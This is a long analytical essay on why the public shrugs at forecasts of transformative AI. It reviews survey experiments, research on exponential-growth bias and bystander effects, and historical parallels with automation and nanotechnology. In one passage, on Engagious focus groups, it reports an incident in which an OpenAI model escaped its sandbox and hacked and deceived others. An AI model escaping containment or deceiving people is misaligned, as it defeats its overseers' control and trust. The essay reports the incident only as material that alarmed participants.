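Menon and Zhang suggested that 2060 might have seemed more credible than 2026, but they did not measure whether respondents believed the forecasts, which is the largest gap in the study. Moving a date closer makes a threat more urgent but may also make it harder to believe, and the two effects could cancel out. Someone who reads that AI will replace nurses within two years and doesn't believe it will give the same answers as someone who believes it and doesn't care, although only the second person is apathetic. Asking respondents after the text how likely the forecast was to come true would help to tell them apart.

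The texts also covered only job losses. A forecast of human-level AI by 2030 might affect people differently if it described cures for disease, or machines that nobody could control. Respondents also read just one short passage, once. Most people form their views of a technology over years, from news, friends and their own use of it, and a single survey cannot show whether hearing a forecast repeatedly would change those views.

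Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. A new version would need new dates, and its respondents would have seen far more capable AI than those in early 2024 had.

A larger experiment on a related question did change views on policy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. Some read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. In a control group that read no statement, 64 per cent thought politicians should intervene. The statements changed the answers by the following number of percentage points:

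| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

These effects are not much larger than the ones Menon and Zhang could have missed, so the two studies may conflict less than they appear to. The texts also differed in purpose. The politician in Battiston and colleagues' text promised particular policies, whereas the experts in Menon and Zhang's only predicted what would happen, leaving readers to decide what the government should do.

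The direction of the argument mattered less when Battiston and colleagues asked about specific policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, education and restrictions on large technology companies. As in Menon and Zhang's pooled result, raising the subject had some effect almost regardless of what the text predicted.

### Arguments that AI could end in disaster

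Other experiments left out the date and gave people reasons to fear AI. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, researchers asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. Respondents then read one of eleven arguments and answered again. The poll, which the researchers called "small and scrappy", had about 570 respondents across four rounds, 500 of them in the main round.

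In the main round, 65 per cent of the 500 people gave the same estimate as before, 20 per cent raised it and 15 per cent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. A gap that large between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates would occur by chance about one time in fifteen, so there is only weak evidence that the arguments persuaded anyone.

One of the eleven texts was a decoy. Respondents were told it argued that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. As expected, it was among the three texts that raised estimates of disaster least, yet respondents rated it the third most compelling. One person even rated an argument four out of five for being compelling, then cut their estimate of disaster from 26 per cent to zero.

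Small changes in presentation mattered more than the arguments did. In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates of extinction risk while only 7 raised them. After the counterarguments were removed, estimates tended to rise instead. The appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive argument. One reader plausibly suggested that it reassured many respondents, because the experts it cited gave extinction a 5 per cent chance, while respondents had started from an average of 24 per cent and a median of 11.

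An hour of discussion changed people's views more than a paragraph of text did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. All of the increase came from people who did not describe themselves as experts.

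| How much people had heard about the risk before | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The newcomers' shift is large, but there were only fifteen of them, and they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even before the talk, the audience's median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues had asked a similar question. The study had no control group, and although the survey was anonymous, people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The speaker, Soares, also co-authored the study. Still, the pattern fits the other experiments, since newcomers can change their views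 a good deal after an hour of explanation rather than a paragraph, while people with settled views barely change theirs.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other fears?

Critics of extinction warnings often make a different complaint, that the warnings are so effective they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and so benefit the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this at the University of Zurich in three experiments with 10,800 participants, mostly American and some British, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

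One group of participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with the control group. The final experiment, in June 2024, repeated measurements from the earlier two.

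| What participants rated | Scale | First test | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines consistently made people think AI was more capable of existential harm. Only the fall of 0.42 points looks like evidence that they distracted people from immediate harms. That fall was borderline significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the many hypotheses they tested, and it disappeared when they repeated the measurement with more people. In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

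This is strong evidence that reading about extinction does not make people take present harms less seriously. It is less relevant to the critics' worry about competition for attention, because a person can rate every danger highly in a survey, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time.

### Jobs, children and a real incident

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for a message that would get people to act. The paper openly argues for mobilising the public to demand regulation. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of fifteen rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

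Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. They ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages reliably, because respondents cannot call everything important. But some message has to come last, and it may still persuade people. The test had no control group and did not check whether anyone acted. It also relied on people's own sense of which messages were compelling, and AI Impacts' decoy shows how loosely that sense can be related to whether a message changes their minds. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as a political matter, and thought it was up to them to retrain.

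Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero too, until they rose after news reports in August 2025 about teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The timing doesn't prove that the reports caused the rise, but it suggests that a particular child's death can prompt people to search for information when expert warnings have not.

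Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that the American research firm ran in July and August, in which conservative and liberal men and women responded to scripts about AI. The report doesn't name a client or give the number of participants. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as evidence that catastrophe was plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

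In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked and deceived others. The incident was named after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The risks, which had sounded like conjecture in July, now seemed real to them.

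The comparison is suggestive at best, because people were not randomly assigned to the two rounds and Engagious changed other parts of the script. The August version, for instance, included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. A randomised experiment by Anelli and colleagues, cited by Battiston and colleagues, provides stronger evidence in the same direction. Workers watched videos of language models doing the main task of their own occupation, so they could see the capability for themselves rather than having to trust a forecast. Watching the videos changed their support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

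The focus groups also heard an optimistic script, but participants did not believe its claims that AI would bring exponential improvements in health, longevity, food production and the economy. Kurzweil promises similar benefits, so people may disbelieve his optimistic predictions as much as they disbelieve other people's warnings.

### Support for rules without much worry

In July, Engagious also found that participants backed six policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe:

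- The Department of Energy should test AI systems for risks.
- AI companies should have to report dangerous incidents.
- Companies should have a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States should tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States should be free to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens should have more say over data centres.

Random samples show equally broad support for regulation. In a survey of 1,330 adults in early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). They preferred standards by 78 per cent to 8, and also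 preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI, by 66 per cent to 21.

Worry and support for regulation go together to some extent. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, as were people who knew more about AI. Political ideology made no difference. But the correlation between worry and support does not show that making people more worried would make them want more regulation. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, concern rose but policy preferences did not change.

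One reason may be that views on regulation had little room to move. If two-thirds of people already want more regulation, a text that frightens everyone slightly will mostly frighten people who are already in favour. People can also want rules for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A parent may want chatbots regulated because of a child's homework, and a conservative may want chip controls because of China. Low worry about superintelligence therefore does little to prevent public approval of AI laws.

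Approval does not put much pressure on politicians, however. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents a choice of three real petitions to sign on Change.org, one optimistic, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43 per cent said they intended to sign, but only about 3 per cent did so, or one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Leaving a survey to sign something publicly on another website takes some effort, and 3 per cent of a country is still millions of people. But anyone relying on the survey answers alone would have badly overestimated the strength of feeling.

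The political statements did not make people more willing to sign either, and reading the optimistic or balanced one reduced willingness by about three percentage points. The statements also moved people's views towards the middle, because optimists responded more to the pessimistic text and pessimists to the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues think this may explain why parties have been slow to take up AI. A party that wants an issue to rally its own side and divide it from the other gains little from one on which voters' views converge.

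Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public does not rank an issue highly, organised interests and officials decide what happens. They point to the political committees that AI's backers have set up to elect friendly legislators. This is a danger for anyone who wants strict rules, but the public's low concern also leaves politicians free to act. Few voters would punish a government for imposing safety standards if only 8 per cent prefer no regulation. The public's general preferences may then matter less than who takes part when legislators settle the details.

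The evidence that people would vote on the issue is weaker. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most Americans back strong measures and are willing to vote against candidates because of their position on AI. The institute has campaigned against federal attempts to override state AI laws, although it says it worded its questions neutrally. Respondents' saying how they would vote also does not commit them to doing so. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Borwein and colleagues, in which candidates who promised to protect workers gained less support when job losses came from automation and AI than when they came from offshoring.

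## Why do forecasts of enormous change so often meet a shrug?

Kurzweil has long argued that his forecasts leave people unmoved because they expect change to continue at its recent pace, and so cannot feel how close the future is. Psychologists have studied this mistake since the 1970s and found that it is real and often enormous. It is less clear how much of the public's response to AI this mistake explains, because other explanations, including that people are being sensible, predict much the same calm.

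### A lake under 1 per cent

Kurzweil calls the mistake the intuitive linear view. In his 2005 book, he illustrates it with a lake owner who stays at home to keep lily pads from choking his fish. The pads double every few days, but for months he sees only tiny patches. When they cover less than 1 per cent of the water, he decides it is safe to go on holiday. He comes back a few weeks later to a covered lake and dead fish. Seven doublings multiply an area by 128, which is enough for pads covering 0.8 per cent of a lake to fill it. If the pads double every three days, that takes three weeks.

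The story is uncomfortable because the owner had been watching carefully. Suppose the first plant covered a millionth of the lake. The pads would need twenty doublings to cover all of it, and after thirteen they would still cover less than 1 per cent. For about two-thirds of the time, he would have seen nothing to suggest that much was happening.

Kurzweil gives two reasons why people underestimate future change. A short stretch of an exponential curve looks almost straight, and people get used to each new pace, so their most recent experience dominates their memory. He thinks experts make this mistake as readily as anyone. At a 2003 conference on the future of life, he recalls, nearly every speaker used the previous fifty years as a model for the next fifty. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as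 they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years. American regulators approved semaglutide, the first highly effective weight-loss drug, for that use eighteen years later. It works by suppressing appetite, whereas both men had been discussing drugs that would let people eat freely.

The lily-pad story also assumes that the owner can see how big his lake is, and forecasters of AI have no equivalent measure. Kurzweil often cites the Human Genome Project, which by his account had sequenced 1 per cent of the genome after seven years and finished seven years later, but biologists knew roughly how long the genome was. Nobody knows how much work machine intelligence requires in total, so nobody could have said in 2005 whether 1 per cent of it was done or a millionth.

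### How badly people misjudge growth

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years and asked them for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. A typical series ran 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value.

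Two years later Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, summed up the error in a formula. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b each year, people answer as if it multiplied by

α·e^(βb)

Here α is a general willingness to name large numbers, and β is the share of the exponent that people take into account. Perfect judgement would give 1 for both. For most people β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the pollution series b is 1, so a person with an α of 1 and a β of 0.20 multiplies by 1.22 a year instead of 2.72 and predicts about 400. With a graph, the same person would predict about 180. A straight line through the last two points would have reached 613, so people's estimates can fall below even a linear projection.

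Seeing more data points does not make people better at extrapolating exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 Dutch psychology students a series rising from 3 to 148 in three, five or seven numbers. The students who saw seven numbers gave forecasts about a third as large as those who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the numbers are closer together. They had found the same effect with pictures, as in their experiments with duckweed spreading over a pond. If the effect carries over to AI, someone who reads about a slightly better model every few weeks may be worse at noticing the trend than someone who checks once every two years. This is conjecture, but it would help explain how people can follow the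 news closely and still be surprised.

People extrapolate exponential series much better when the numbers fall than when they rise. Timmers and Wagenaar gave other students falling series, and the best quarter of them extrapolated correctly. With the middle student's values for α and β, the prediction for a series that falls from 22,026 to 403 in four years would be about 10 after another five. The correct value is 3, so the prediction is off by a factor of four, compared with more than fifty for the rising series. Kurzweil's best-known charts show the rising amount of computation that 1,000 dollars buys. Charts of the falling cost of a fixed amount of computation might have persuaded more people.

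The bias also costs people money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, define it as the tendency to treat exponential functions as straight lines when judging them intuitively. They found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other household differences. Their companion paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, reports that when consumers were shown loan payments that implied an annual interest rate of 50 per cent, the typical consumer underestimated the rate by about thirty percentage points. According to *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants in one experiment expected savings to grow in a straight line over forty years. At 5 per cent interest, 1,000 dollars would grow to only 3,000 that way, but it grows to about 7,000 with compound interest.

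People don't know that they are bad at judging exponential growth. In *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, Levy and Tasoff (2017) found that laboratory participants overrated their ability to answer questions about exponential growth, and even their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet. Someone who trusts their intuition has little reason to look for help, or to believe a forecaster whose curve looks wrong to them.

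### Correcting the mistake during the pandemic

The best evidence that growth bias affects political opinions comes from the first weeks of COVID-19 in the United States. For *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), Lammers, Crusius and Gast ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In one, participants estimated the total number of American cases on each of the previous five days. They put the early totals too high and the later ones too low, so they underestimated the growth by about 46 per cent. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

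In another experiment, some participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine a steady pace. Their estimates followed the real curve more closely, though not fully. In the last experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the total fifteen days ahead. Half had to write down four intermediate estimates, three days apart. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of people who answered in one step.

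In both experiments, the people who received help also supported social distancing more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence about the estimates, since differences that large would arise by chance in about one in fifty or one in forty trials. Still, as Kurzweil would predict, people wanted more done about the growth when they understood it better.

Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that instructions about exponential growth didn't help, and neither did breaking the task into yearly steps. Lammers and colleagues suggest that the pandemic made people readier to learn, because it threatened them personally and filled the news. A simpler explanation is that Lammers and colleagues told participants the doubling time. In the older experiments, people had to work out the growth rate themselves, and Wagenaar and Timmers concluded that this was the part they got wrong. Someone who knows that a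 number doubles every three days only has to double it five times to project it 15 days ahead.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, warned that a seminal study in this literature is seriously flawed, although researchers increasingly cite it. But many other tests have supported the finding that people underestimate exponential growth. For instance, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people, who extended straight-line trends accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy.

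Another objection is that the experiments fix the right answer in advance by asking people to assume that nothing will stop the growth. Outside the laboratory, something usually does, and Schonger and Sele (2021) acknowledge in *Intuition and exponential growth* that a curve that levels off may fit the long run better. Someone who guesses low has made a mathematical mistake, but the guess may still be right about what happens in real ponds, epidemics and perhaps computing.

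Many of Kurzweil's scientific critics were making that kind of judgement. Modis and Allen understood exponential growth but argued that this particular case would slow down. Kurzweil partly conceded the point in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, an organisation that records the lives of prominent people. He called accelerating change "motherhood and apple pie" because everyone agrees with it. But he added that people who have lived through the acceleration either assume it will stop or don't think about it, and neither response is a mistake in calculating exponential growth.

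Some recent evidence about AI fits the linear view. In March 2026 a slight majority of Americans told Quinnipiac pollsters that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Even experts who understand exponential growth made forecasts below the recent trend. In April the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected AI's record for the length of a software task to little more than double by the end of the year. At the pace METR estimated that spring, a doubling every three months, it would have grown about sevenfold. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but growth bias would also have led them to predict one.

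### Far away, crowded out, or waiting for someone else to move

The most familiar of the other psychological explanations is that the predicted change seems far off, but the weak results for construal level theory count against it. The surveys fit better with the idea that people can expect a change soon and still think it concerns somebody else. Far more Americans expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 than expect it to be able to do most of their own job. Psychologists have known since Neil Weinstein's 1980 experiments with students that people tend to rate themselves less likely than their peers to suffer misfortunes.

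Another explanation is that people can worry about only so much at once. The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the phrase "finite pool of worry" in writing about climate change. In one of her examples, Argentine farmers' concern about the climate fell as their concern about politics rose, although the climate had not become any safer. On this view, AI ranks below health care and inflation because those problems have already used up people's capacity for worry.

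The pandemic was a large natural test of the theory, and the evidence went against it. Researchers who surveyed the same people in Britain before the pandemic and again in June 2020 found that concern about climate change had held up. A later study that Weber herself worked on found that COVID had drawn attention away from the climate but had not reduced worry about it. People who worried more about one tended to worry more about the other. Similarly, in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction did not make people take AI's present harms less seriously. Attention seems to be scarcer than worry, which would explain why Americans express concern about AI when a pollster raises it but name something else when asked what matters most.

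People also look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room, then pumped smoke in through a wall vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When two actors in the room glanced at the smoke and carried on writing, only one student in ten did. In groups of three real participants, someone reported the smoke in only three groups out of eight. If each person had acted as they would have alone, someone would have reported it in 98 per cent of the groups. Students who stayed put said afterwards that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

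Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes leaving the building socially acceptable. Smoke is better evidence of a fire, but people who react to smoke alone risk looking foolish. He thought that AI has no such alarm, so there would be no moment when everyone could agree to take it seriously without embarrassment.

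The essay describes academics like Aaronson well, who wondered whether he had dismissed the Singularity to fit in. It describes the general public less well. If people stayed calm because others looked calm, they would underestimate how worried others were, but Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll found that Americans slightly overestimated how many others feared extinction. The original experiment also tested only ten students with the actors, and later research on bystanders found that the effect weakens when the danger is clear.

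Yudkowsky's idea may still apply to what people do. Americans hear AI executives warn of catastrophe, then see them keep building the technology and inviting everyone to use it. A bystander could reasonably trust the experts' behaviour over their warnings.

People may also reject a forecast just because it sounds absurd. This saves time, since most strange predictions are wrong, but it also leads people to dismiss the ones that are right. It probably explains much of the early hostility to Kurzweil, whose book combined charts of computer prices with predictions of robots in the bloodstream and a universe that "wakes up". It doesn't explain the public's response to AI today, because by 2023 most Americans already accepted that AI might well become more intelligent than humans.

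### The case for a shrug

Someone who ignored every forecast of human-level AI between 1960 and 2020 would have lost nothing by it, though all these accounts treat indifference as a mistake. Herbert Simon's twenty-year deadline passed without human-level AI, and so did the twenty-year deadlines that others set after him. Outside assessors judged most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 false. People who remember these failures, or who only have a vague sense that experts often promise such things, have correctly learned that these forecasts tend to be wrong.

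How much should a new forecast change their minds? That depends on how often people would make such a forecast even if it were false. The following numbers are invented, but they show the reasoning. Imagine 1,000 possible worlds, and suppose that human-level AI is about to arrive in 50 of them, or 5 per cent. A well-known expert predicts it in 90 per cent of those worlds, which makes 45. In the other 950 worlds it is not about to arrive, but an expert predicts it anyway in 60 per cent, which makes 570. Someone who hears the prediction must be in one of 615 worlds, and in only 45 of them is it correct:

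45 / (45 + 570) = 7.3 per cent

The forecast has raised the estimated chance from 5 per cent to about 7. A careful listener would hardly react, and so would look apathetic to others.

The conclusion depends mostly on the figure of 60 per cent, which may not be far off for AI. Forecasters can gain money and attention from bold predictions, some hope the technology will save them, and others are honestly mistaken. Their wording is also often vague. If "the Singularity" can mean anything from clever chatbots to immortality, people can announce that it is near in almost any world, so listeners learn very little from the announcement. They learn nothing more from hearing it repeated when every speaker relies on the same chart.

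Events can be much more informative than forecasts. Suppose AI proves a famous theorem in 80 per cent of the worlds where human-level AI is close, but in only 10 per cent of the others. Seeing such a proof leaves 36 of the 45 worlds with a correct forecast and 57 of the 570 with a false one, so the chance that the forecast is correct rises to 36 out of 93, or about 39 per cent. Someone who reasonably shrugged at Kurzweil in 2005 therefore can't use the same argument to shrug in December 2026, unless they think AI would have been just as likely to prove the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture in a world where human-level AI was still far away.

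A 7 per cent chance of something enormous may draw little attention, even though it seems to deserve it, because individuals can do so little about it. People insure their houses against much smaller risks, but they can buy a policy that pays out to them. Nobody can buy protection from the effects of superintelligence, and no single citizen can do much to change when it arrives or how safe it is. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters have little reason to study politics, because one vote almost never decides an election. The same reasoning applies to AI with more force, since a few companies and governments make the important decisions.

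This is a better defense for private citizens than for anyone with influence. A legislator, a university or a large employer can affect what happens, so a small chance of enormous change is a reason for them to prepare. The argument also justifies spending little time on the subject, but it is not a reason for anyone to be confident that the forecast is wrong.

### What is the audience supposed to do?

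Kurzweil's presentation may have added to the problem. His 2001 essay opens by promising readers 40 trillion dollars just for reading and understanding it, and he insists that he is serious. He goes on to say that progress will "literally get out of our control" and that people will lose the illusion that they have a hand "on the plug". He expects the resulting superhuman intelligences to seem like servants to biological humans, satisfying their needs and desires. If he is right, the change will be good for readers and will come whatever they do, which leaves them only the task of understanding it.

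John Hawkins, who wrote that "folks shrugged" in 2005, made a similar complaint about Kurzweil's latest book in the Morning Star, a British socialist newspaper. The summary above his review expresses amazement at the book's "blithe dismissal of people as a passive mass" (*The many and the singularity*). The complaint is not entirely fair to Kurzweil, whose 2005 book includes a chapter on dangers, with proposals for defensive technologies and for giving up some narrow lines of research. But governments and laboratories would have to carry out those proposals, and he mostly asks ordinary readers to look after their health so that they live to see the result.

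In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 248 samples, with more than 27,000 participants, in which people read or saw warnings about dangers such as smoking or disease. The warnings changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they also told people what they could do and that it would help. Most forecasts of transformative AI omit this advice, whether the forecaster expects paradise or extinction. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people who feared for their jobs turned to retraining, which is something an individual can do.

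However, most of the dangers in Tannenbaum's collection have a well-known remedy, while AI may not. Telling people that a petition or a phone call will make superintelligence safe could be effective but untrue.

### Automation and nanotechnology

Americans argued intensely about some earlier forecasts of technological upheaval, including those about automation in the early 1960s. President Kennedy said in 1962 that keeping everyone employed while machines replaced workers was the main domestic challenge of the decade. Two years later, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*, which predicted that computers and automatic machines would break the link between work and income. It called for a guaranteed income for everyone. Congress set up a national commission on automation the same year.

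Unemployment had been above 5 per cent for several years, and workers in mines, docks and factories could see the machines arriving and bargain over them through their unions. In 1960, dockworkers on the Pacific coast agreed to let employers bring in new equipment in return for pension money and guaranteed earnings. In 1966 the commission recommended a minimum income and public jobs for those who could not find work, but it also concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment had by then fallen below 4 per cent, and interest in automation faded as it fell. Americans who had never worried about automation turned out to be roughly right about the following decades, except in the places and trades that lost their jobs.

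Nanotechnology in the 2000s is a better example of public indifference. By the middle of the decade, the American government was spending about a billion dollars a year on it. The computer scientist Bill Joy had warned in a widely read Wired article that tiny self-copying machines might destroy the living world, and Kurzweil had made nanotechnology essential to the Singularity. Yet when Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed Americans in 2004, more than 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. The few products on sale, such as sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers, gave them no reason to find out more.

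People also reacted differently to information about nanotechnology. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave some Americans a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits. Those who generally trusted markets and authority became more favourable, while those with more egalitarian values became more worried. People who don't know much about a technology apparently judge it by what they already think of business and government.

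So far the indifferent majority has been right about nanotechnology's most dramatic forecast as well. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil recalls a Nobel laureate who dismissed Joy's fears by saying nobody would see self-replicating nanomachines for a hundred years. Kurzweil answered that a hundred years' worth of progress at the current rate would take only twenty-five. Those twenty-five years ended in 2026, and nobody has built such a machine. He repeated the estimate in 2005, which would move the date to 2030.

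| | Automation, 1960s | Nanotechnology, 2000s | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had people heard of it? | Yes, widely | Most had heard little or nothing | 95% of Americans had heard at least a little |
| What could they see? | New machines at work, and high unemployment | A few consumer products | Chatbots, at home and at work |
| What could they ask for? | Union agreements, retraining, a guaranteed income | Little beyond safety tests | Regulation, which most support but few rank first |
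| Did the dramatic forecast come true? | No | Not so far | Undecided |

The public response to AI looks more like the response to automation than the response to nanotechnology. People have heard of AI, many use it, and more are worried than hopeful. But there has been no visible harm on the scale of the unemployment of the early 1960s. Public alarm ordinarily depends on such harm, so the response to AI is not unusual. If the forecasters of an intelligence explosion are right, however, the visible harm may come too late to serve as a warning.

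### When the forecast comes with a date

Exponential growth bias explains why people fail to see for themselves where a trend is going, but it is much less useful for explaining why they don't respond once somebody has told them. The owner of the lake had to work out when the pads would cover it. If a botanist had told him it would happen in three weeks, he would have had nothing to calculate. Kurzweil has been telling people since 1999 that human-level AI will arrive by 2029. When Menon and Zhang gave Americans forecasts with dates as close as 2026, a nearer date generally didn't make them more concerned or more supportive of new policies.

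Kurzweil could reply that the linear view affects people earlier, when they judge whether a forecast is credible. They feel that progress is slow, so they dismiss a date like 2029 as ridiculous. This is plausible, and no experiment has ruled it out. But then the immediate reason for their indifference is disbelief, and people have many other reasons to disbelieve, including sixty years of failed forecasts and suspicion of those who profit from new ones. Correcting the linear view would help only with people who already trusted the data.

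The pandemic experiments succeeded under conditions that AI forecasts rarely meet. Participants could accept the number of cases as a fact because it came from counting sick people. They also knew exactly what social distancing involved and could start immediately. To accept a forecast of AI in 2029, people have to trust the forecaster's judgement about which numbers matter, and they have no specific action to take in response.

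Distrust of the source fits several results well. Participants in Engagious's focus groups found an actual escape by an AI model more alarming than warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, and expert opinion was the least persuasive of the arguments that AI Impacts tried. Distrust also fits the long period when scientists rejected Kurzweil's dates. But it can't be the whole explanation now, because most Americans accept that AI may surpass them and say that it is developing too fast. Those people mostly believe the forecast, or enough of it to be worried. They lack a party they trust on the issue, or any step that seems likely to make a difference, and more evidence of exponential growth would change very little for them.
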